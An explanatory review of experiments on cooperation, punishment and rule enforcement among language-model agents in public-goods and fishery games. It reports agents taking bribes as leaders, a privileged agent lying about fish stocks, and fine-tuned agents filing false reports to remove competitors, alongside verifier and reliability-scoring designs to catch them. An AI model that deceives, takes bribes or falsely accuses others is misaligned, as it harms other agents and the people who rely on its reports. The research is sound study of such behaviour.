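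The losses fell entirely on the sanctioning group. Agents outside it earned 40 tokens each if they gave nothing. Members gave 17.8 tokens on average and would have earned 50.7 without fines. They each spent about 3.8 tokens per round on punishment, and punishment reduced their earnings by 15, to about 35.7. An agent could therefore gain more than 4 tokens a round by leaving a highly cooperative group.

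Members already gave 17.8 of 20 tokens, so perfect compliance would have added only 1.3 tokens to each member's payoff. The fines may have helped keep contributions that high, and some may have hit high contributors, since the paper does not report whom these agents punished. Either way, the group spent far more on enforcement than cooperation was worth. This result comes from only one run. Excessive punishment is not limited to reasoning models, since GPT-4o mini, a chat model, lost 7.5 tokens per agent per round to punishment over five runs and finished barely above 40.

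### Rewards and punishment

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. The ratio of punishment to reward doesn't show how much the agents punished overall. Llama's ratio was only 0.06, yet its agents spent twice as much on punishment as o1-preview's did. If the ratio counts tokens, each Llama agent gave away about 18 of its 20 sanctioning tokens as rewards every round. GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of Li and Shirado's bystander tests, but it spent almost nothing on punishment when it could reward instead.

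Rewards destroy nothing, but offsetting the gain from free riding takes many more reward tokens than punishment tokens. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. Six punishment tokens cancel that gain, whereas each contributor would need to receive 16 more reward tokens than a free rider.

Rewards also have to continue while everyone cooperates, whereas a successful threat of punishment then costs nothing. If each member gives away 16 tokens in rewards and receives 16, a member that contributes but gives no rewards is 16 tokens better off every round. The others cannot single out this second-order free rider later, because the players' labels change before the record shows what it did.

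One o1-preview agent seems to have benefited in this way. In round 9, it contributed everything, received 19 reward tokens and earned 66 tokens in total. It can have given away at most 5 tokens, even if every other member contributed fully. In Gürerk's companion experiment with people, cooperation declined in a group whose members could only reward one another.

Rewards probably did not sustain Llama's cooperation. One Llama agent proposed to "reward all agents equally", which gives nobody a reason to contribute more. Llama also gave between 18.4 and 18.9 tokens when the researchers made punishment weaker or more expensive, or cut the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.2. They ran each of these checks only once, but the results suggest that Llama would have contributed anyway.

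Models may also be reluctant to propose personal sacrifices to enforce rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate about the rules for their own society in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would impose. No run produced a rule that agents should give up their own resources to punish a peer.

### Four patterns and the reasons given for them

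Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns:

- The four chat models became more cooperative over time and mostly settled in the sanctioning group.
- o1-mini became less cooperative, left the sanctioning group and eventually gave nothing.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort kept to a fixed contribution, usually 10 tokens.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched back and forth between cooperating and free riding.

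The agents' explanations show how some of this happened. One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1 because it thought sanctions could encourage others to contribute. It contributed 10 tokens, but the others fined it so heavily that it finished the round with −10.71. From then on it stayed out of the group and contributed nothing, citing that loss. Agents could leave the group for free, so punishment could only reform those that stayed.

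An o3-mini agent at medium effort gave exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. Everyone else did the same, so it had no deviation to punish and no exceptional contribution to reward. Each agent in such a group earns 46 tokens but could earn 52 if everyone gave more. Enforcing the norm of giving half doesn't help the group reach that higher payoff.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave. When deciding what to contribute, the chat models appealed to cooperation in 91.5 percent of their explanations and argued for free riding in 0.1 percent. For o1-mini, the figures were 28.1 and 28.3 percent. But when choosing a group, both kinds of model gave economic reasons 94.5 percent of the time, so the chat models did consider their own payoffs, at least in what they wrote. A Llama agent argued that giving everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my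 own payoff". In a group of seven, the agent loses 15.4 tokens by giving everything, so it is wrong about its own payoff unless rewards make up the loss.

Some of the difference between reasoning models and chat models may come from how accurately they calculate payoffs rather than from their motives. An agent that wrongly believes contributing is profitable can look more generous than one that calculates correctly, even if their motives are the same. We cannot settle this from the models' explanations, because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its choice.

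### What the dispute over reasoning is about

Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models follow incentives, since those in ALIGN mostly helped when a good reputation benefited them and mostly refused when it did not. On this view, the free riders in the sanctioning game acted as they did because nobody could build a reputation.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters to this argument:

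| | Sanctioning game | ALIGN's donor game |
|---|---|---|
| Can others recognise an agent later? | No, labels change every round | Yes, messages name it |
| What are agents told about the end? | Nothing, only the current round | Either the last round or that play continues indefinitely |
| What goal does the prompt state? | None | To maximize the agent's own total payoff |
| How do agents respond to bad conduct? | With tokens | With words, and by refusing to help |
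| Does the response cost them anything? | Yes | No |

The sanctioning game's prompts are not quite neutral about goals either. They show an agent its cumulative payoff and a history that can include its rank, along with the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy". A reasoning model might easily take this as an instruction to win.

Incentives explain some of the results well. If o3-mini's high-effort agents earned more outside the sanctioning group than inside it, leaving was sensible. Incentives explain o1-preview's behavior less well, because its agents left more than half the time even though, by the same calculation, they earned about 47 tokens inside the group and 40 outside. Incentives also don't explain why o3-mini gave 10 tokens at the lower effort settings, since 10 is neither the selfish choice nor the best one for the group.

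Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning more directly by adding it to a single model. In a one-round public-goods game with four players and a return of 0.5, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of runs when it answered immediately and in 33 percent when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. This is good evidence that reasoning changed the choice, but both sides would predict the result because free riding is the selfish choice in a single round. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning steps itself, and one set ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", which comes close to giving the model a goal.

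The effect also varies by model family. In the same game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 99 percent of runs without extended thinking and 93 percent with it. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, cooperated in only 23 percent.

Li and Shirado then had groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting them, but the partners gradually cooperated less. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. A far-sighted agent should have noticed that agents do poorly when they all free ride, but the researchers did not tell agents in advance that the game would repeat, and no agent could refuse or punish a particular free rider.

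A model can respond to the stated length of a game without long reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game than a finite one, even though they ignored an announced last round. They seem to have associated indefinite games with cooperation without working out why the end matters. A test of whether a model follows incentives should therefore change the payoffs as well as the description.

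### What newer models do when told to maximize their points

*CoopEval*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, includes a useful comparison. Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-Instruct. They told every model to maximize its own points in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gives up 1 point by cooperating and gives the other player 2.
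- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and undercutting the other slightly is profitable.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns.
- In a three-player public-goods game, each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player.

In *CoopEval*, when agents played once with no way to enforce cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Even GPT-4o free rode about 80 percent of the time in the public-goods game. At the same return of 0.5, it cooperated in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's runs, where the prompt stated no goal. *CoopEval* gave GPT-4o a goal and also asked it to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut its cooperation to 33 percent in Li and Shirado's game. Both differences may have lowered cooperation in *CoopEval*, and comparing these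 studies cannot separate their effects.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of several ways to sustain cooperation. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 7 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59 | 63 | 65 | 99 |
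| New partners, with a record of their conduct | 32 | 28 | 20 | – |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 23 | 15 | 9 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 87 | 85 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 106 | 114 | 100 |

Turning reasoning on raised Gemini's payoffs in some rows of the table and lowered them in others, by no more than about 8 points in any row. Payoffs don't directly measure cooperation, since a model can also earn points by exploiting others. Still, these results fit poorly with a general rule that reasoning makes models antisocial. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a model with reasoning switched off is no longer like the older chat models.

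Together, the studies suggest that reasoning affects behavior most when the prompt doesn't specify a goal. A reasoning model is then more likely than a chat model to treat maximizing its own payoff as the goal. When the prompt includes that goal, recent reasoning and chat models behave similarly.

### Why contracts did better than reputations

A mediator in *CoopEval* chooses an action for every agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player can delegate without being exploited by the other.

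A contract changes the payoffs through payments between players. Without a contract, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to its partner, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

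The payment works like a fine, but it goes to the victim, so nothing is lost. The program collects it automatically, so agents can't leave enforcement to others. The agents wrote and voted on the mediators and contracts, so one good proposal was often enough. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a mediator made it worthwhile, which lowered the average for mediation.

Reputations relied on agents to enforce cooperation. The models defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so a good record brought little benefit. Several models also free rode in the first round of the public-goods game, which immediately gave them bad records.

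Cooperation was slightly lower when agents were also given the records of past partners, which should help them recognise a justified refusal, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Reputations also worked a little better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found in ALIGN. This is weak evidence against their account, because another round was always at least 70 percent likely, and 50 percent is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma.

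The last column of the table shows what happened when simulated users switched to whichever models earned more. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, this selection removed what little there was. With repeated play, a mediator or a contract, cooperation became almost complete. Competition between self-interested agents therefore need not destroy cooperation if the rules reward it.

Other recent work also favors preventing offences over having agents pay to punish them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes a condition that tests whether agents will pay to punish defectors or leave it to others. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions, and its own experiments also favor prevention. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026)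 keeps punishment but lets only a single leader punish. None of these papers compares reasoning and chat versions of one model as peer punishers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would use the sanctioning game and one model with its reasoning switched on and off. In one condition, the program itself would take 1 token for every token an agent withholds. In a group of seven, withholding a token saves an agent only 0.77 tokens, so this deduction would make giving everything the selfish choice. If reasoning makes models follow incentives, agents with reasoning should contribute at least as much as those without it. If they still contribute less, incentives cannot explain the difference.

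Repeating the ordinary game once with fixed labels and once with a stated goal would show how much each matters. If both were changed at once, their effects could not be separated, which is the problem now.

A model can contribute willingly and still refuse to punish, so enforcement needs a separate test. The researchers could add a programmed free rider that contributes everything from the round after it receives six punishment tokens, and tell the agents about this rule. Each other member then gains 4.6 tokens a round. An agent that spends all six tokens itself recovers them after two rounds, so even a selfish agent should punish early in the game if it expects nobody else to, and should stop in an announced last round. A model that still punishes in the last round is enforcing a norm even though it loses tokens by doing so, while one that never punishes is either reluctant to punish or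 waiting for others to do it. Repeating the test with only one agent able to punish would distinguish between these two explanations.

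## Shared rules and appointed enforcers

When any agent can punish any other, each must decide for itself what counts as an offence and whether to accept a loss to punish it. A group can instead agree on a rule that defines offences, or appoint an enforcer who is responsible for punishing them.

### A rule that the agents vote on

Many commons experiments with language models have no costly sanctions. They build on GovSim, a fishing game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents choose their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. Even the best model kept the fish stock from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months, while every other model emptied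 the lake within about two. GPT-4o mini lasted one month, but it lasted 12 when the prompt warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Agents in GovSim can agree on such a limit, but if one of them ignores it, the others can only complain.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, added punishment and a vote. Ten agents share a lake. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the current stock. If R fish remain after the harvest, the stock in the next round is

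R + rR(1 − R/K)

where r is the growth rate and K, set at 300, is the most the lake can hold. Growth peaks when the lake is half full. It then yields 45 fish a round in the "rich" setting (r = 0.6) and 15 in the "harsh" one (r = 0.2). The agents don't see this formula and have to learn from results. They also need to eat, and a run ends when the lake is empty or the first agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little.

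After fishing, each agent sees what a few randomly chosen peers did and may punish one of them. The agent itself, rather than a program, checks for violations by comparing its peers' conduct with its own strategy and the group's policy, both written in ordinary language. It names an offender or nobody. Each agent then proposes a policy, and all of them vote. The winning text appears word for word in the next round's prompts.

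Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds and settled at a lower efficiency (the group's catch as a share of the best sustainable catch). In the harsh setting, these three models lasted longer if their agents started with altruistic strategies, while the smaller models collapsed early whatever their agents' starting strategies. Only one pair of models differed significantly in this setting.

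The published policies suggest that GPT-4o was slow to correct its policy, though the researchers think it was too cautious. Both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1 had lowered its recommendation to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o took until round 30. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1 was also telling agents to pay part of their earnings into a common pool, although the game gave them no way to do so.

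To find out what the vote contributed, Gupta and colleagues ran three of the models after removing the vote, information about how well peers were doing, or both.

| | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote and information about peers | About 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The first figure follows from the average of 21.0 across all four versions. Voting helped with or without information about peers, probably because that information can lead agents to copy whoever is overfishing. But the benefit depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o averaged 16.7 rounds and the other two models 32.3.

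The study provides much less evidence about punishment. The researchers removed it only from a simulation of simple rule-following programs. When they switched it off at round 15, cooperation fell faster and the lake emptied sooner. The language models could punish in every version, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it. Under the published settings, agents also gave up nothing when they punished, so they had no reason to leave it to others.

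### Rules written as code

If a program enforces a rule, no agent has to volunteer to do it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets five agents in a GovSim lake write laws in Python. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round. Laws can cap catches, fine offenders, move money between agents or remove a member. Money taken from one agent must go to another or to a shared treasury, so fines don't destroy any money.

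Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups without laws. This result is promising but tentative, because the difference is no longer significant after correction for the study's six comparisons.

Laws barely helped when the lake could feed only four of the five agents. One group in 40 avoided starvation with laws, compared with none without them. Agents often proposed removing members, but voters passed only 3.4 percent of those proposals. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every proposed removal passed, yet only 15 percent of groups avoided starvation. With a treasury stocked in advance, 27.5 percent of groups avoided it, mostly because agents voted to share the treasury out.

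The vote also protected members less well than these figures suggest. Rehm tested one removal law and changed only when it would take effect. The law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had noticed it. Approval fell to 33 percent when the preview named the agent who would be removed later. Designers who let agents vote on rules should therefore show them whom a rule could affect later, though this is only a partial remedy.

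### A leader who sets the fines

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney give one agent the power to punish. Five agents each receive 10 points per round for 15 rounds, and every point contributed returns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each agent, depending on the version of the game. The same agent leads in every round, sees all the contributions and can fine the other four, up to a total limit per round. The leader loses no points by fining, and no one receives the fined points.

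This removes the second-order free-rider problem, because the leader saves nothing by not enforcing the rules and can't rely on anyone else to do it. The leader also has a selfish reason to enforce them. At a return of 0.5, it earns 5 points when a member contributes 10.

Some games made corruption possible by letting members offer the leader points with a private note. The leader accepted or refused before setting the fines, and accepting did not oblige it to be lenient. In other games, the researchers also replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. They ran each version both with private records and with a public history of contributions, offers to the leader, its replies and its fines.

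The 4,320 games used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. All agents aimed to maximize their own earnings, but some leaders were also told to maximize the group's earnings, and some of those were told to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table shows the two extremes. A group earns 50 points a round if nobody contributes, and an average of 125 across the three returns if everybody contributes everything and nobody is fined.

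| Average group earnings per round | Fines only, private | Fines only, public | Payments, private | Payments, public | Paying free rider, private | Paying free rider, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, leader's own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, leader's own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
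| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

No group played without a leader, so these figures can't show how much the fines helped in the first place.

### What a small payment buys

Luna's leaders imposed smaller fines on members that offered a bribe. When records were private and the leader pursued its own earnings, it fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no bribe and 1.8 points if they did. At a return of 0.5, an agent gains 5 points by keeping its 10. A fine of 7.7 points turns that gain into a loss, but a bribe of 1 point and a fine of 1.8 still leave the agent 2.2 points ahead.

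The leader also loses from this exchange, because it collects 1 point from the bribe and gives up the 5 it would get if the member contributed fully. Members under these leaders also tended to contribute more in the round after a refusal, by 2.9 points. A leader acting only to gain points should have refused the bribe, or taken it and fined the member anyway. Luna's leniency therefore looks more like a habit of returning favors than a calculated abuse of power.

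Telling the leader to put the group first reduced the losses, but it still fined free riders less if they made an offer: 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 if they didn't. Even the higher fine is too small to deter an agent that gains 5 points by free riding. A leader that puts the group first has a reason to fine lightly, because each fine immediately lowers the group's total. This may also be why Haiku's groups earned less under such leaders even when nobody could pay the leader. Members contributed only 2.1 points on average, compared with 6.2 under leaders pursuing their own earnings.

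Haiku's members hardly ever offered bribes, but its leaders wasted points fining the scripted free rider. They generally fined more when it joined, and it never responded to fines.

### Why public records made things worse

When the scripted free rider was present, publishing the record lowered group earnings in all six combinations of model and instructions, and the drop was significant in five. In Luna's groups with a self-interested leader, members' average contributions fell from 6.3 to 3.2 points. Members could now see an agent contribute nothing, pay 1 point and go unpunished, and they began making more offers themselves.

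Baltaji and Varshney separate the loss caused by the free rider's missing contribution from the loss caused by everyone else's reaction. When records were private, the free rider lowered these groups' earnings by 14.8 percent, and only 2.3 percentage points of that came from the reaction. When records were public, earnings fell by 22 percent, and 12.1 points came from the reaction.

Bribery cannot be the whole explanation, because Haiku's members also contributed less under some leaders when records were public, even though they offered no bribes. Seeing one agent persistently free ride may have been enough to discourage them. The public record showed both the free rider's behavior and the leader's, so the experiment doesn't show which one lowered contributions.

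When nobody could pay the leader, Luna's groups earned slightly more with public records under all three sets of instructions, so publicity was not harmful in itself. Public records seem to help members learn from how free riders are treated. Members learn to contribute if free riders regularly lose points, but to pay the leader if a small payment protects free riders. They also could not use what they learned about the leader to replace it or leave, unlike agents that can choose a group without sanctions.

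### A manager who pays to punish

In Seyedin, Yun and colleagues' *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a manager pays for punishments and rewards out of its own payoff. Five agents receive 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token returns 0.32 to every member. The manager sees who gave what and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token it spends removes 3 tokens from an agent's payoff or adds 3 to it.

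Appointing a manager still helps with second-order free riding, because the manager can't leave the cost of punishing to anyone else. A free rider gains 13.6 tokens by keeping its 20, so 5 punishment tokens are enough to make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider then contributes fully, the manager gets back 6.4 tokens in the next round alone.

Researchers tested six models in June 2026, counting a model as cooperating if it contributed anything at all, even one token. Grok 3 cooperated 16 percent of the time in groups that could not talk, 95 percent in groups that could talk, and 100 percent in groups that could talk and had a manager who could punish. The researchers report a rise from 16 to 100 percent once a manager could punish, but most of that rise also occurred with talk alone. Qwen Plus rose from 0 to 62 percent with talk alone and cooperated 56 to 76 percent of the time with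 both talk and a manager.

Mixed groups provide a fairer test, because they could talk in both conditions. Groups that each combined five of the six models cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time with an elected manager. Without one, cooperation fell to between 80 and 90 percent in every combination except the one without Qwen. A manager therefore seems most useful when a group includes an agent that isn't persuaded by talk. These are small experiments, and Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 percent of the time in one of their experiments and 55.5 percent in another with the same stated conditions.

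The study also varied who could see punishments. When everybody saw them along with the manager's reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions. When the punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens, they broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21 percent in both conditions. The changes are small, but they are consistent with the results for Luna without bribes, where visible enforcement did no harm.

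### Choosing and replacing the enforcer

Agents in this game elected a manager every five rounds. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did in 4 of 48. The opposition split its votes, and incumbents could vote for themselves. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections do not correct bad leadership, but in many of these groups nearly everyone was contributing, so voters had little reason to replace the manager.

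A salary of 5 tokens a round made the manager's job more attractive, and Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok began offering private deals, which they had not done when the job was unpaid. Claude and Qwen, which had already made deals, made more, and GPT-4o made none in either case. Some of the researchers' examples were not corrupt, such as an offer to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent did the same. Another was a promise to reward cooperators in return for a vote, which is close to what a good manager should promise.

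Elections look more useful when candidates differ. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave groups in GovSim elected leaders who could propose a policy and report on the harvest but not fine anyone. Voters mostly chose candidates whose prompts made them care about the group. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total harvest was 55.4 percent higher in groups with elected leaders than in groups without leaders. Some of this gain may come from the candidates' own restraint, since they fished too and the leaderless groups had no members with such prompts.

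Elections can protect a group from a bad permanent leader. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, the total harvest averaged 221 units under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 179 under elected leaders and 101 under a permanent leader who wanted to outdo the others. Appointing a permanent leader is therefore better than holding elections only if the designer can tell which agent cares about the group.

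Giving one agent extra power without any duty to the group can seriously harm the group. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one of four agents moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. Across 11 models, these groups were less likely than groups of equals to last all 12 rounds. They were 34.5 percent less likely when the last agent had the same catch limit as the others, 72.7 percent when it could take everything that remained, and 87.3 percent when it could also lie about the size of the stock. The agents could not punish one another, so the game shows how models use privilege for themselves rather than how they enforce rules.

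### Agreeing a rule or appointing an enforcer

Using a leader takes fewer model calls than voting. In Gupta and colleagues' game, proposing and voting takes two calls per agent, or 20 a round for ten agents, whereas a leader can set everyone's fines in one. A group could avoid most of its calls by voting only when conditions change. But if members must enforce the voted rule at their own expense, the second-order free-rider problem returns. Having a leader or a program enforce the rule avoids this problem.

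Neither method guarantees consistent treatment. The policy GPT-4o agents adopted by vote was to keep effort at 0.6 or lower while "ensuring high enough payoffs for survival", so two agents could reasonably disagree about whether a hungry member that chose 0.7 had broken it. With a single leader, only one agent interprets the rule, but Luna's leaders fined the same contribution differently depending on whether the member had offered to pay. A rule written as code avoids both problems, though it can only take into account what the program records.

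A voted rule is also harder to abuse than a leader's power. An agent has to win over a majority to misuse a voted rule, and Rehm's voters rejected nearly every removal whose victim they could see. A leader can misuse its power alone, and a bribe of a single point was often enough to make it do so. Appointing a second agent to watch the leader would not solve the problem, because members could bribe that agent too.

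A designer can instead reduce a leader's opportunities for corruption, most simply by blocking payments to it. Where the system records contributions reliably, a program can also set the fines and leave the leader only the cases that the record does not settle. Members should be able both to see what a leader does and to remove it, but nobody has yet tested whether agents with both powers would remove a corrupt leader. Baltaji and Varshney's agents saw leaders take bribes but had no vote. In the study by Seyedin and colleagues, agents could vote and mostly kept their manager.

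## Handling false accusations

The leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's experiment saw every contribution. On a large platform nobody can watch every agent, so the operator has to rely partly on agents' reports about one another. If a report can get an agent removed, another agent may gain by filing a false report against a competitor that did not break the norm. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests how agents use a reporting system and compares five ways of acting on their reports.

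### Three settings and one penalty

Agents compete for 15 rounds under a written set of norms. Each round, an agent takes one main action. It can also send a private message and report other agents, giving a reason. Agents read in the prompt that everyone is responsible for reporting violations and that a report may get its target banned.

- In the marketing setting, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. Sixty-four simulated users vote for their favorite posts, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
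- In the chatbot setting, the program pairs agents at random and gives both the same user request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner earns 1 point. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms.
- In the fishery, adapted from GovSim, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 a round, and everyone sees the catches. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

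The only penalty is removal, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The other agents see a list of removed agents but not who reported them.

Half the agents in each group were meant to comply and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. They trained the compliant agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs they used prompts instead. In the mildest prompt, they told bad agents to win at all costs but didn't mention reports. In the second, they hinted that removing competitors would help, and in the third, they explicitly told agents to use reports to remove competitors.

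### Who filed false reports

At first, the system removed any agent as soon as another agent reported it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the compliant ones did. The system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as bad ones, so it was close to useless. In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the system removed bad agents faster than compliant ones.

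Some bad agents stated their motives in their reasoning. One marketing agent decided to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The fine-tuning data contained nothing about reports or competitors, so the models had extended a narrow kind of bad behavior to a new situation. They made more false reports after training on 20,000 examples than after 10,000. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern across the three settings.

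In the marketing and chatbot settings, the mildest prompt led agents to make only modestly more false reports, and they needed at least a hint about removing competitors to make as many as the fine-tuned agents did. In the fishery, though, the mildest prompt led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Whether incentives explain the difference

Ye and Steinhardt argue that the fine-tuned agents were responding to what each setting rewarded. Marketing agents compete for a fixed number of votes, so they gain from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. In a fishery, an agent that overfishes threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report it.

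This account fits the numbers in two of the settings. If all 64 users vote, 16 marketing agents average 4 votes each, and removing any one raises the average for the rest to 4.27. In the fishery, the stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. Removing an agent that takes 100 therefore saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes its sustainable share.

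The account fits the chatbot setting less well. A win there is worth 1 point however many agents remain, so removing an average rival doesn't change an agent's expected reward. It could still improve the agent's place on the leaderboard, which the prompt told agents to think about. If the account is right, false reports should also be more common in small groups, because removing one marketing agent gains each of the others 0.27 votes in a group of 16 but only 0.02 in a group of 64. Yet the rate of false reports stayed about the same across group sizes. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worth making at any group size, or that the models cannot adjust their strategy this finely.

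Better evidence may also have made the fishery's reports more accurate. Every fisher sees the others' catches as plain numbers, while a marketing agent sees a rival's post without the product description and can't easily tell whether a claim is false. This could explain part of the difference between the settings, and hiding the catches would be a simple test. It doesn't explain why bad agents in the marketing setting did worse than compliant ones, which had the same evidence.

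### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt's five designs differ in whether they check a report and in what happens to an agent whose report fails.

1. **Remove on any report.** Nobody checks anything.
2. **Verify first.** Qwen3-0.6B, a very small and cheap model, reads the norms, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. It gives a score of 0 (no violation), 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 (clear violation), and only a 1 removes the target.
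3. **Remove failed reporters.** The same model checks each report, and if it rejects one, the program removes the agent that filed it.
4. **Weight by reliability.** Each agent has a reliability score based on its earlier reports, and an agent with a poor record has less power to trigger a check.
5. **Escalate.** Reliability falls further with each additional false report.

The fourth design calculates reliability from v, the number of an agent's reports that the verifier upheld, and f, the number it rejected:

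(α + v)/(α + β + v + f)

The constants α and β set the starting score. Ye and Steinhardt chose α = 2 and β = 1, so a newcomer starts at 2/3. This scoring method is standard for sellers and other traders online, and goes back to Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002).

When an agent reports another, the program adds the reporter's reliability to a running total for the accused agent. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the case, the total returns to zero, and the verdict goes on the record of every agent that contributed to it. A newcomer's reliability is high enough that a single report from one triggers a check. Several liars together can also force a check, but they can't get anyone removed unless the verifier makes a mistake.

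With equal weights, an agent can earn credit with accurate reports and spend it on false ones. Ye and Steinhardt call this laundering. One remedy is to count each false report k times:

(α + v)/(α + β + v + kf)

The fifth design goes further and counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on:

(α + v)/(α + β + v + kf(f + 1)/2)

Suppose an agent has filed 5 valid and 3 false reports, and k is 3. Its reliability is 7/11 (0.64) with equal weights, 7/17 (0.41) if each false report counts three times, and 7/26 (0.27) with escalation. None of these reaches 2/3, so the agent can no longer trigger a check with one report. But it may report the same target once a round, so it can still trigger a check with two reports at 0.64 or 0.41, and with three at 0.27.

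The next table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to keep its reliability at 2/3.

| False reports filed | Equal weights | Threefold weights | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

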